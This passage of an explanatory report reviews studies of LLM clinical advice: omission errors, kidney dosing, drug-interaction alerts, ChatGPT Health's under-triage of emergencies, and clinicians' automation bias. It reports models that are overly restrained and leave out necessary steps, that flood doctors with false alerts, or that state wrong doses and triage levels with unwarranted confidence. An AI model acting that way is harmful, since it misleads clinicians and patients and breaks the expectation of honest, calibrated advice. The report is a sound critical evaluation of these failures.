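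Safety was highest at a middle level of restraint. A model with very little restraint recommends so much that some of it is harmful, while a very restrained model leaves out necessary steps. OpenAI's o3 mini had the most restraint of any model, at 70.1%, but OpenAI's models as a group had lower safety and completeness than the others. The researchers then prompted two models to be less restrained. GPT-5, which had been cautious, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe.

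No single prompt will suit every tool. In the July version, a prompt that encouraged completeness improved the general LLMs but made the clinical tools worse. Longer plans also weren't reliably safer. In the December version, the average number of actions a model recommended was not clearly related to how many harmful errors it made, so which steps a model adds matters more than how many.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the question. An open-ended request lowered the quality of decisions for all 30 models, typically by about 10 points out of 100. A detailed checklist raised it for 28 of them, but typically by only 2 points. The checklist also led 28 of the 30 to make more claims that the record didn't support. In one case, it led a model to add a useful assessment of the patient's sore mouth. But the model also stated that the patient had an inflamed oesophagus,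 which nobody had confirmed, and advised interrupting radiotherapy without checking whether it was still under way.

A doctor should ask for a specific kind of plan, for example "list the tests this patient needs before chemotherapy", instead of just asking "what next?". A long list of headings may lead the model to fill in every one, even if the record contains nothing relevant.

Gringras compares the incentives behind cautious models with those behind defensive medicine. In a survey of 824 American doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% reported practising defensive medicine. Doctors who fear lawsuits order too many tests, because courts punish a missed test more than a needless one. Developers may create the opposite problem, a model that says too little, if their training heavily penalises harmful statements but barely penalises harmful omissions.

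Tools can overestimate or underestimate urgency, even on the same kind of question. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. As the title indicates, OpenEvidence leaned towards caution. Too much caution sends people to hospital needlessly, but this usually does less harm than keeping a patient with an emergency at home.

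NOHARM probably understates the downsides of needless care. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored money and the time of doctors and laboratories, so many wasteful tests ended up in the uncertain category. A hospital that chose a tool by its NOHARM score alone could get safer care plans but much longer waiting lists.

### Limits of the evidence

NOHARM measures only potential harm, and a doctor might reject bad advice or add a missing step. Some steps are so routine that a doctor would take them without a reminder. Counting omissions can therefore overstate the danger to patients, particularly when the doctor knows the disease well.

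The list of actions could also distort the measured balance between errors of omission and commission. If a model gives dangerous advice that matches nothing on the list, such as an invented dose, the scoring has no obvious way to count it. And because the researchers built the list from the suggestions of eight LLMs, it may lack a necessary step that none of them suggested, which seems most likely for rare diseases. LLMs also grade the plans, so a plan that only implies a step may get no credit for it.

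Expert agreement was high by the study's own definition, at 95.5% for actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though one rater expects mild harm from an omission and another expects severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agree, which makes the label more trustworthy but leaves some dangerous errors out. If each rater independently recognises a truly severe omission 80% of the time, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8³).

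Experts disagree more in some other studies than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where pairs of experts gave the same score 84% of the time. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 141 important, but both considered only 71 important. A hospital that checks its own tool should therefore expect the number of important omissions it finds to depend heavily on who reviews the output.

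All 100 cases came from one academic medical centre. Wu and colleagues tried to use raters from different institutions, but acknowledge that the ratings reflect how academic centres practise. A plan that is appropriate at Stanford may require a scanner or an allergist that a rural clinic doesn't have. The cases were also mostly low-urgency outpatient problems from frequently consulted specialties. They probably include few very rare diseases, so the best tool's 2.9% would be a poor estimate of its risk for the woman with porphyria.

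Each system gave one answer to each written case. It could not open the patient's chart or ask questions, and the doctor could not follow up with "what have I missed?", which might have recovered some omissions. The researchers also added missing information to some cases so that a single answer was possible, which may have made those cases easier.

Grading a single answer also can't show how a model handles what happens next. Suppose a model correctly recommends the porphobilinogen test for the woman with porphyria, and the result comes back normal. Light breaks down porphobilinogen, so a sample left in sunlight can give a falsely low result. The next necessary step is to ask how the staff stored the sample and perhaps to repeat the test. A model that got full marks for its first plan could still leave out this step.

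## Advice that overlooks what makes a patient high-risk

A care plan can include every standard step and still harm a patient who can't safely have the standard treatment. LLMs learn from medical writing that mostly describes what works for typical patients, so their usual answers are right for most people but can be dangerous for the exceptions.

### How ordinary advice becomes dangerous

Each recommendation in this table would be reasonable for many other patients:

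| Patient | Overlooked fact | Wrong recommendation | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | The kidneys clear very little of the drug | Full dose of the antibiotic cefepime | Confusion and seizures |
| Liver failure | Cirrhosis, with fluid in the abdomen | Ibuprofen for back pain | Kidney failure or internal bleeding |
| Pregnancy | She is 20 weeks pregnant | Ramipril for high blood pressure | Damage to the fetus's kidneys, or its death |
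| Many medicines | He already takes simvastatin | Clarithromycin for a chest infection | Muscle breakdown that can damage the kidneys |
| Weakened immunity | She takes drugs that protect a transplant | Yellow fever vaccine, which contains live virus | Serious infection with the vaccine virus |
| Childhood | He is six and has flu | Aspirin for the fever | Reye's syndrome, which damages the liver and brain |
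| Old age | She is unsteady and has fallen before | Diazepam for poor sleep | A fall and a broken hip |

How much an overlooked fact matters depends on the drug. For a drug given regularly, the average level in the blood is roughly:

average level = dose per hour ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body rids of a drug each hour. If the kidneys normally account for 90% of a drug's clearance, a patient with 10% of normal kidney function has 19% of normal clearance (9% from her kidneys and 10% from other routes), so the usual dose gives her about five times the usual level. If the kidneys account for only 10% of clearance, the usual dose raises her level by about a tenth. A model's dosing advice must therefore account for how her body removes each drug as well as her kidney failure.

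The number of possible drug interactions grows faster than the number of drugs a patient takes. A patient on n drugs has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to check, which is 10 pairs for 5 drugs and 66 for 12.

A patient can also have several risk factors at once. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, describe overdosing as a cause of preventable drug reactions in older patients, especially those with impaired kidneys. In a frail woman of 85 with weak kidneys, a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle, can look normal because she has little muscle.

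A doctor may not know the fact that makes a patient high-risk, or may not type it in. But an LLM can also be given the fact and fail to use it, or use it and still get the dose wrong.

### A rare disease that makes a standard drug unsafe

A hypothetical 31-year-old woman who is 35 weeks pregnant arrives at a labour ward with a severe headache. Her blood pressure is 172/112 and she has protein in her urine. These are signs of severe pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that can lead to seizures. Magnesium sulphate is the standard drug for preventing them.

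She also has myasthenia gravis, a rare disease in which antibodies disrupt the signals from nerves to muscles. Magnesium weakens the same signals by reducing the release of acetylcholine, the chemical that carries them. A dose that most women tolerate could leave her unable to breathe without a ventilator.

Another hospital treats her myasthenia, so the diagnosis isn't in the labour ward's record. Her medicine list does include pyridostigmine, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for that disease. The advice could go wrong in several ways:

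- **The doctor types in only the pregnancy findings.** The LLM recommends magnesium, which is the right answer to the question it received.
- **The doctor pastes in the medicine list too.** The LLM treats pyridostigmine as background and still recommends magnesium.
- **The doctor mentions myasthenia.** The LLM warns against magnesium but doesn't suggest another drug, so she remains at risk of a seizure.
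- **The LLM replaces the magnesium but not the rest of the plan.** It recommends labetalol, a common choice for the blood pressure, which is a beta blocker and can also worsen muscle weakness.

A safe plan would include an alternative seizure drug, such as levetiracetam, and involve a neurologist and an anaesthetist early. Software that checks prescriptions for contraindications could block the magnesium, but only if someone had recorded the patient's myasthenia, and the patient would still need a replacement drug.

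Wrongly recommending magnesium to women with both pre-eclampsia and myasthenia would barely lower a model's average score. If 1 in 5,000 women with pre-eclampsia had myasthenia, a model that always recommended magnesium would be right 99.98% of the time. LLMs also seem weakest on rare combinations. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that LLMs did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training.

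### Doses for failing kidneys

An LLM can recommend dangerous drug doses even when the doctor has told it that the patient has kidney failure. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested six free or widely available tools between July and September 2025 on three invented cases: a woman with sudden kidney failure, an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis and a 2-year-old girl on very intensive dialysis. Six investigators asked each tool for a dose of one of two antibiotics, cefepime or meropenem. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from the literature and their own experience.

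On average, the tools' doses matched the agreed ones 63% of the time. OpenEvidence did best at 94%, followed by Claude, Copilot and Perplexity at 69%, ChatGPT (running GPT-5) at 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 28%. These scores include partial credit for doses with the right daily total but the wrong schedule.

The answers also changed when the same person repeated a question. Across three attempts, ChatGPT's highest daily dose was on average nearly six times its lowest, compared with one and a half times for OpenEvidence. A doctor who asked ChatGPT only once could not have seen this variation. ChatGPT also never expressed uncertainty about its ability to answer, while Claude did every time.

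One answer about the 2-year-old shows how convincing a wrong dose can look. Claude calculated her dialysis clearance correctly and used standard equations to estimate how fast she would lose the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, without explaining how it chose that dose. The literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of her weight. She would get between a quarter and a half of the dose she needs, so a serious infection could keep spreading even though her chart lists the right antibiotic.

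Three difficult cases can't establish an error rate for ordinary prescribing. Experts often disagree about doses for patients on dialysis, and no outside doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Almost every answer also recommended measuring the drug level in the patient's blood, which could reveal a wrong dose if the hospital can do the test quickly.

Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* that average accuracy can hide differences between models on borderline cases where guidelines are unclear. They designed a test of 100 invented kidney patients to examine those cases separately.

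### Checking a whole list of medicines

Doctors and pharmacists make medication errors too. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 5% of patients suffer preventable harm from medicines, and that more than a quarter of these cases are severe or life-threatening. An imperfect model could still help if it catches errors that people miss.

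In a study from Singapore, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases containing 91 prescribing errors. A typical patient had 13 drug orders, and 16 of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, 48 moderate harm, and 14 minor harm or none. Six pharmacists looked for the errors with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

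| Reviewer | Errors found | Share of alerts that were right | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% | about 44% |
| Pharmacist with Claude | 61% | 57% | 66% |

Pharmacists working with Claude were the most accurate, though the overall differences were not statistically significant. They still missed a third of the errors that could cause serious harm. They also found 43% of inappropriate doses and schedules, compared with 52% when working alone, which is a concern for patients with failing kidneys.

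A model built for medicine did better against less experienced doctors. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated answers to 30 medication-safety vignettes without knowing who had written them. The model and doctors in their first or second year after graduation scored about the same on correctness (4.73 and 4.53 out of 5). The raters scored the model higher on medication safety, with a median of 5 against 4. Thirty vignettes is a small sample, and a senior pharmacist would have been harder to match.

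A model can also give so many warnings that they lose their value. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025. They asked it to report only interactions serious enough to warrant changing or avoiding a drug, and compared its answers with those of UpToDate's interaction checker, a standard reference tool.

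GPT-5 raised 726 alerts, or about seven per patient. A patient on eight drugs has 28 possible drug pairs, so seven alerts would mean that about a quarter of them were dangerous. UpToDate rated only 80 of the 726 interactions (11%) as serious and listed no interaction for 349, so a doctor who read every alert would have spent most of the time on false alarms. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as serious enough to modify treatment.

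The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% measures how often GPT-5 chose the same label as UpToDate, "modify treatment" or "avoid the combination", for 84 patients with serious interactions. It is not the share of dangerous interactions that GPT-5 found. The paper's counts also conflict, since it gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient but reports that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one. UpToDate can be wrong as well, so some of GPT-5's extra alerts may have been justified.

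Real patients' records give a better idea of where a model's reasoning fails. Normand and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, review the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician judged its work. The model flagged every patient in whom the clinician saw a problem and correctly cleared 83% of the others. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right response for only 46.9% of patients.

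The researchers found 178 failures among 148 patients. Failures to reason about the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. For example, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the individual, or was too confident when the record left something uncertain. Better drug knowledge would therefore fix only a small part of the problem, at least for this model.

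The 46.9% success rate doesn't represent ordinary practice, because the team deliberately chose many complicated patients. The records also contained codes but no written notes, so some context was missing. The clinician saw the model's suggestions while judging them, which may have made its results look better, and no doctor independently reviewed the same records for comparison.

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with simulated consultations that contain a hidden risk, drawing on a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions. Most other tests give the model a list and ask it to look for problems. A consultation is closer to practice, where a patient may mention her pregnancy in passing and nobody asks whether it affects the prescription.

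### The ChatGPT Health test

Advice can also overlook how fast a patient is getting worse. The best-known test of this covers ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Patients use it without a clinician, so the test results don't directly measure the tools doctors use, but they do show what advice a patient may have followed before seeing a doctor.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 vignettes, and three physicians agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. They tested each vignette in 16 versions, which gave 960 answers. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks,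 seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of its answers about emergencies. It did much better with cases of intermediate urgency, choosing correctly in 77% of answers about patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and 93% of answers about those who could wait weeks. For patients who could stay at home, 65% of its answers were too cautious. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), these patients were told to seek "immediate medical care", but Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that none of them were sent to an emergency room and that the typical advice was to book an appointment. ChatGPT Health did recommend the emergency room needlessly in 22% of its answers about patients who could have waited 24 to 48 hours.

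The 52% error rate comes from 33 errors in 64 answers, all about two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). Its error rate across all six emergencies was 17%, though that figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

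The patient in the asthma case looked safer than she was. She could speak in full sentences, which ChatGPT Health repeatedly cited as reassuring, but her blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. In the version of the case that included these test results, ChatGPT Health told her to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers.

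The test also covered suicide risk. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but the banner appeared unpredictably. For one patient who described a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none when the prompt also contained laboratory results and vital signs. Overall, it appeared in 17% of answers to patients who named a method and 20% of answers to those who didn't. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the totals support that less strongly than the single case does, so "erratic" would be a better description.

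### OpenAI's reply and the test format

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study didn't reflect typical conversations and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in one message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions.

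The journal's reviewers had raised similar concerns before publication. One asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to consider open-ended answers and pointed out how few emergencies the test contained. The researchers replied that they needed a fixed format to isolate the effects of race, gender and other factors. They also argued that real patients write less complete messages, so chatbots are unlikely to do better in real use. That isn't certain, because a chatbot can ask a real patient for missing details.

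Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original vignettes and changed how the question was worded and how the model had to answer. These are the results for the same asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies:

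| Wording | Form of answer | Advice scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text results look worst mainly because of the scale, which has no option for "today". When models answered the patient-style messages in their own words, every answer that counted as a failure fell in the "24 to 48 hours" category. For the two patients described only by symptoms, models typically advised getting seen the same day and going to the emergency department if certain things happened. In 60% of the free-text answers, the next step depended on something the patient should check or report, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

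The format also affected the results in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. They first concluded that natural conversation restores performance, but dropped that general claim after the larger test.

Their criticism makes 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini, according to the original study's log. On the asthma case with test results, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16 answers. The comparison is loose because the six models were given only one of the 16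 versions of the case, but the gap suggests a weakness in the product as well as in the test. The physician who checked the replication disagreed with labelling the asthma case an emergency, so the correct answer is partly a matter of judgement.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is probably won't reveal these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in nearly 96% of all their answers.

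CBS News reports in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* that OpenAI changed the product in July 2026, rolling out Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for health questions and medical records. The January results may not apply to the changed product.

### Differences between groups of patients

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. Among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 17.0% of answers about Black patients and 14.3% of answers about white patients. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men.

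This null result is weak evidence of equal treatment. The 95% confidence interval for Black patients' odds of an error runs from about half to more than seven times the odds for white patients. Of the 35 errors in this comparison, 33 came from the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about other diseases. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients.

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13.3% of answers when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when nobody did. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Patients whose families tend to dismiss their symptoms could therefore get worse advice, whatever their race or gender.

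Normand and colleagues found the same kinds of medication-review failure across demographic groups. That is mildly reassuring about bias, but no group was free of these failures.

Tests that change only a patient's stated race can miss another source of inequality. Suppose a model makes a serious error for 10% of patients with kidney failure and 2% of everyone else. In a group where 5% have kidney failure, it will make serious errors for 2.4% of patients. In a group where 15% do, the figure is 3.2%. The model responds the same way to patients who differ only in race, but the group with more kidney failure still has a serious error rate one-third higher.

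There is even less evidence for some of the patients most at risk. Ceylan and colleagues excluded pregnant women and children, and the youngest invented patient in Ong and colleagues' study was 17. Hambrick and colleagues included two children, both on dialysis. The ChatGPT Health test didn't compare languages. Mount Sinai says its researchers next plan to study children's care and use in languages other than English, among other subjects.

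## How wrong suggestions change clinicians' decisions

A wrong suggestion can injure a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers have often found clinicians accepting wrong suggestions and ignoring right ones. In the best trial on rare diseases, doctors with an LLM made many more correct diagnoses than doctors without one. But when doctors with an LLM were wrong, they were much more likely to be confident in their diagnosis than doctors without one who were wrong.

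### Automation bias and anchoring

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea of automation bias, or checking a machine's output too little, to research on aviation. According to AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, people are especially likely to rely too much on automation when they are short of time or overworked. Hospitals often bring in AI tools to save doctors' time, but a doctor who carefully checks every answer saves very little.

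AHRQ also describes automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. If 2% of a model's answers contain a serious error, a doctor has to check 50 answers on average to find one, and may well have stopped checking by then.

Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first idea. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with porphyria asks an LLM for possible diagnoses before forming a view, and it lists irritable bowel syndrome first. The abdominal pain and normal scans fit that diagnosis, so the doctor may treat the weak arms as a separate problem. Doctors also anchor on their own first ideas and on those of colleagues. If the model repeats an old diagnosis from the chart, the doctor may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

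Doctors could try to avoid anchoring by making their own diagnosis before they ask the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors got the AI's opinion before making their own diagnosis and others got it afterwards. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this result doesn't show which is safer when the AI is wrong.

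Wrong advice can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the radiologists were rating images, so these figures don't carry over directly to LLMs. The review suggests that fluent, confident prose could worsen the bias toward accepting AI suggestions, but it found no study that had tested this.

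### Why rarity makes it harder to object

A doctor who has never seen porphyria has little experience to help judge an AI's suggestion about it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Both problems arise with rare diseases, because almost every doctor is a non-specialist in any given one, and checking a suggestion may mean reading a handful of case reports or waiting weeks for a genetic test.

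Doctors also get little feedback when they miss a rare disease. A doctor who wrongly accepts an AI's advice about pneumonia will probably find out within days, because the patient gets worse. If she wrongly accepts a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome for a woman who has porphyria, another hospital may make the right diagnosis years later and never tell the doctor, who would then go on trusting the model as before.

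Rarity also makes correct advice harder to accept. As the calculation with Bayes' rule showed, most suggestions of a given rare disease in ordinary practice are false alarms, so a doctor has good reason to be sceptical when a model suggests porphyria. She may then dismiss a correct suggestion that would have ended the patient's search for a diagnosis.

Long-term use could weaken doctors' judgement further. AHRQ warns of deskilling, in which clinicians get worse at a task because they rely on automation to do it. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Most doctors have little skill in any one rare disease to begin with, but they could get worse at thinking of alternatives when the common explanation doesn't fit.

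### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

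| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The raw differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, somewhat smaller than the adjusted ones.

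These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice. They appear to cover all six vignettes, and the advice on three of them was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point overall gap means a gap of about 28 points on the vignettes with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have read the errors.

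The trial had no group that worked without AI, so its results can't show how much of the gap in scores was harm from the flawed advice. That depends on how the physicians would have scored on their own. At 74%, the good advice helped them a lot and the flawed advice did almost no harm, while at 84%, nearly the whole gap is harm. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that at least some of the gap is harm, because wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline.

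The result shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make physicians immune to automation bias. It doesn't show that training is useless, since every participant had received it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge could reduce the bias among 72 AI-trained physicians.

### More correct diagnoses, and more confident errors

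Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial of RaDaR, their open model for rare diseases. The comparison group worked without an LLM. In January 2026 they recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished the trial. The physicians worked in internal medicine, neurology or paediatrics and had a median of four years' experience.

Each physician diagnosed five written cases, based on real patients with rare diseases at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers cut each case off before the diagnosis or any definitive test. The physicians first answered from their own knowledge, then tried the same cases again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR.

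| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| All diagnoses that were wrong and held with high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points compared with search alone (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Both groups spent a little under four minutes per case. This is the strongest evidence so far that an LLM can help ordinary doctors diagnose rare diseases.

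The last row of the table, which follows from the rows above it, is more worrying. RaDaR's users made fewer wrong diagnoses (51% against 72%), but diagnoses that were both wrong and highly confident rose from about one in five of all diagnoses to one in three. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis is more likely to start treatment than one who is unsure, who may order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

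Chen and colleagues also report a "calibration error" of 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it. For each case, they took the gap between the physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result, which was 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one:

calibration error = average of |result − confidence| over the five cases

This measure differs somewhat from calibration in the usual sense, because a physician who is always 50% confident and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated yet scores 0.5. The share of wrong diagnoses held with high confidence is easier to interpret, though the researchers call the whole confidence analysis exploratory.

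The researchers left out the eight physicians who didn't finish, and most of them seem to have come from the RaDaR group. If each group started with 42 physicians, as planned, six dropped out of the RaDaR group and two dropped out of the other. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the other two had got every case right, RaDaR's lead would still be about 11 points.

Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, as in most tests of rare-disease diagnosis, so the trial couldn't measure false alarms. The graders also accepted closely related diagnoses as correct. In its accuracy tests, RaDaR had listed the right disease for about two-thirds of Peking Union patients, but physicians using it in the trial were right only about half the time. Although the cases were different, some of these physicians probably saw the right diagnosis and didn't choose it.

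### Doctors and models struggle with the same patients

A doctor is most useful as a check on a model if she does well on the cases the model gets wrong. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that doctors often do not do well on those cases. They gave seven LLMs the admission records of 158 patients at West China Hospital who had one of nine rare blood diseases, and compared the models' lists of diagnoses with the diagnoses the hospital's doctors had written on admission.

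Patients who were hard for doctors to diagnose tended to be hard for the models too. The correlation was 0.57 when the researchers scored the models on whether the right disease was in their top ten, and 0.65 when they scored them on how high they ranked it.

How often doctors and models fail on the same patients matters a great deal for safety. The doctors' first diagnosis was correct or in the right direction for 59.5% of patients, and the best model, o1-preview, had the right disease in its top ten for 70.3%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail for about 12% of patients (0.405 × 0.297). If the doctors also failed on every patient the model failed on, both would fail for about 30%. The actual figure is between the two, since in some cases the doctor was right and the model wrong, or the reverse.

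The models did worst on four diseases, including AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal proteins build up in the organs. These diseases tend to affect several organs and cause vague symptoms. The patients' records contained fewer of the words that point to the diagnosis, so a doctor reading them would have as little diagnostic information as the model.

The team then ran an experiment with 28 physicians from the hospital, ranging from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five cases alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved the scores of the less experienced doctors and of those from other specialties, and their scores no longer differed significantly from the haematologists'. The haematologists didn't improve significantly.

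When the model's list didn't include the right diagnosis, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were 46 times higher than when the list included it, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800. Showing the model's reasoning didn't help, and the odds ratio in that case was 54.

The odds ratio is less alarming than it sounds. Doctors wouldn't be expected to improve after reading a list that lacks the right answer, and the ratio combines answers that didn't change with answers that got worse. Performance did sometimes decline, but the odds ratio doesn't show how often.

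Physicians rated the model much less useful when its list was wrong. They gave these ratings only after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis, so the ratings aren't evidence that physicians could spot bad advice.

### Citations and explanations that mislead

Developers often add citations so that doctors can check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

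Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help turned 110 wrong answers into right ones, but 23 right answers became wrong. What the physicians thought of the citations made a large difference:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

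Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it, but those who thought a citation backed it usually gave up their own correct answer. The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to believe that its sources supported it, so the citations might not have caused the whole difference.

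For a rare disease, a tool may find only a paper on a related condition. Doctors should therefore check that a source exists and that it covers the right disease and kind of patient.

Explanations can also lead clinicians to trust wrong suggestions. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

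### Good advice that doctors ignore

In several trials, doctors who could use an LLM scored lower than the LLM did alone, which suggests that they didn't use some of its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources only, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

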